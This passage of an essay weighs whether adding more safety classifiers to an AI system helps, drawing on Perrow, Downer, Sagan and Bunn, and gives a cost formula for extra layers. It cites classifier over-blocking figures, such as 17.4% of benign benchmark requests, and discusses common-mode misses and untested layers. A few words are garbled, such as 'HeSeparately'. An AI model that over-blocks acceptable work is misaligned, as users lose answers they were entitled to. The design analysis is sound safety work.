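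Even so, 0.05% is only 500 refusals in a million queries, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. Such a low rate also depends on the traffic. Jordan found that an Anthropic classifier blocked 17.4% of benchmark requests that resemble dangerous ones. Weapons are a narrow subject with a distinctive vocabulary, and most people never ask about them, whereas prejudice can appear in a conversation about almost anything. A first-stage check for prejudice would therefore have to send far more traffic to the next stage or miss far more.

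### When redundancy reduces safety

Researchers have debated for decades whether adding safeguards can make a system more dangerous. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that precautions can create new kinds of accident by making a system more complex. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises Perrow's theory in terms of two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect one another in unplanned ways, and tightly coupled if a change in one part quickly affects many others. One of Perrow's examples is the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

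Downer uses an imaginary aircraft to show that redundancy can reduce safety even if every part fails independently. The aircraft can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 1 in 10 chance of failing during a flight, and 1 in 10 of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With n engines, the chance of disaster is

1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

The first part, 1 − 0.99ⁿ, is the chance of at least one explosion, and 0.09ⁿ is the chance that all the engines fail without exploding. The total is 2.8% with two engines and 3.9% with four. Each extra engine makes a complete loss of power less likely but is another engine that can explode. Boeing used the same reasoning, with far smaller probabilities, to argue that its 777 is safer with two engines. Each extra guardrail similarly reduces the chance that all of them miss something but adds its own wrongful blocks.

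The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, applied this kind of argument to the guards at nuclear facilities. After the September 2001 attacks, experts called for more guards, and Sagan warned that adding them could increase the risk they were supposed to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three mechanisms: common-mode error, where one fault defeats several guards at once; social shirking, where each guard relies on the others; and overcompensation, where people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three.

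*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, showed how much the answer depends on the assumed numbers. If each of n guards has a probability e of stopping an attack, the force stops it with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Sagan's model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective and lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points for each guard added. Bunn instead assumed that each guard keeps 85% of their effectiveness each time a guard is added.

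| Guards | Force effectiveness if each loses 15 points | Force effectiveness if each keeps 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

In Sagan's version, adding a sixth guard leaves the facility with no protection, while in Bunn's, six guards protect it about as well as five. Bunn also listed ways a larger force helps. For instance, guards may run away if they expect to lose a fight, and a larger force can require two people to be present for critical tasks. There was no public data on how strong these effects were, so Bunn recommended measuring them in exercises with mock attackers.

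Although software doesn't shirk, the people who build and use it might. A team that knows three more filters will check an answer has less reason to test the model for bias. A manager may allow a chatbot to send rejection letters automatically because it has guardrails. Both effects are plausible, but their strength in AI companies is as uncertain as it was among the guards.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's criticism of redundancy but reject the conclusion that accidents in complex systems are inevitable. They consider redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. They recommend removing the hazard, simplifying the design and reducing the links between its parts. The recruiter could do this by having people decide on every application using fixed criteria, and using the chatbot only to write up the decisions. The chatbot could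 still choose warmer words for one group than for another, but it would no longer affect who gets recommended.

### When another layer helps

The value of another guardrail depends on what it changes in the system as a whole. If it stops a additional harmful outputs and blocks b additional acceptable ones, and if M is the cost of a miss and B the cost of a wrongful block, it is worth adding when

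aM > bB + the cost of running it

In the example of a million outputs, suppose a second guardrail can block an output by itself and its errors correlate with the first guardrail's at 0.5. It stops another 225 harmful outputs and blocks another 4,925 acceptable ones, or about 22 acceptable outputs for each harmful one. Adding it is therefore worthwhile only if a miss is at least 22 times as bad as a wrongful block, even if the guardrail costs nothing to run. The stricter threshold considered earlier blocked about 80 more acceptable outputs for each additional harmful one it stopped, so adding a second guardrail can be better than making the first one stricter, provided that the second catches different things. If the misses correlate at 0.5 but the false positives are independent, the ratio rises from 22 to 44.

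A company can find out which case it is in by running the new guardrail on real traffic without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a month with their final design. The company should compare the new guardrail's verdicts with those of the existing layers and check whose acceptable outputs it would block. Because layers can affect one another, the company also needs to test the complete stack, and to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, a prompt or any guardrail.

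The company also has to be able to tell when a layer stops working. It can regularly test each guardrail by bypassing the layers in front of it and sending it outputs it ought to block. It can also decide in advance what happens if a guardrail returns no verdict. In *Redundancy in Designs*, Yellman (2006) argues that an earlier article in the journal *Risk Analysis* overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. HeSeparately distinguishes failures in which one part brings down another from those with a common outside cause. With guardrails, developers need to separate the layers better if one's failure disables another, and they need a guardrail that works differently if both miss the same stereotype.
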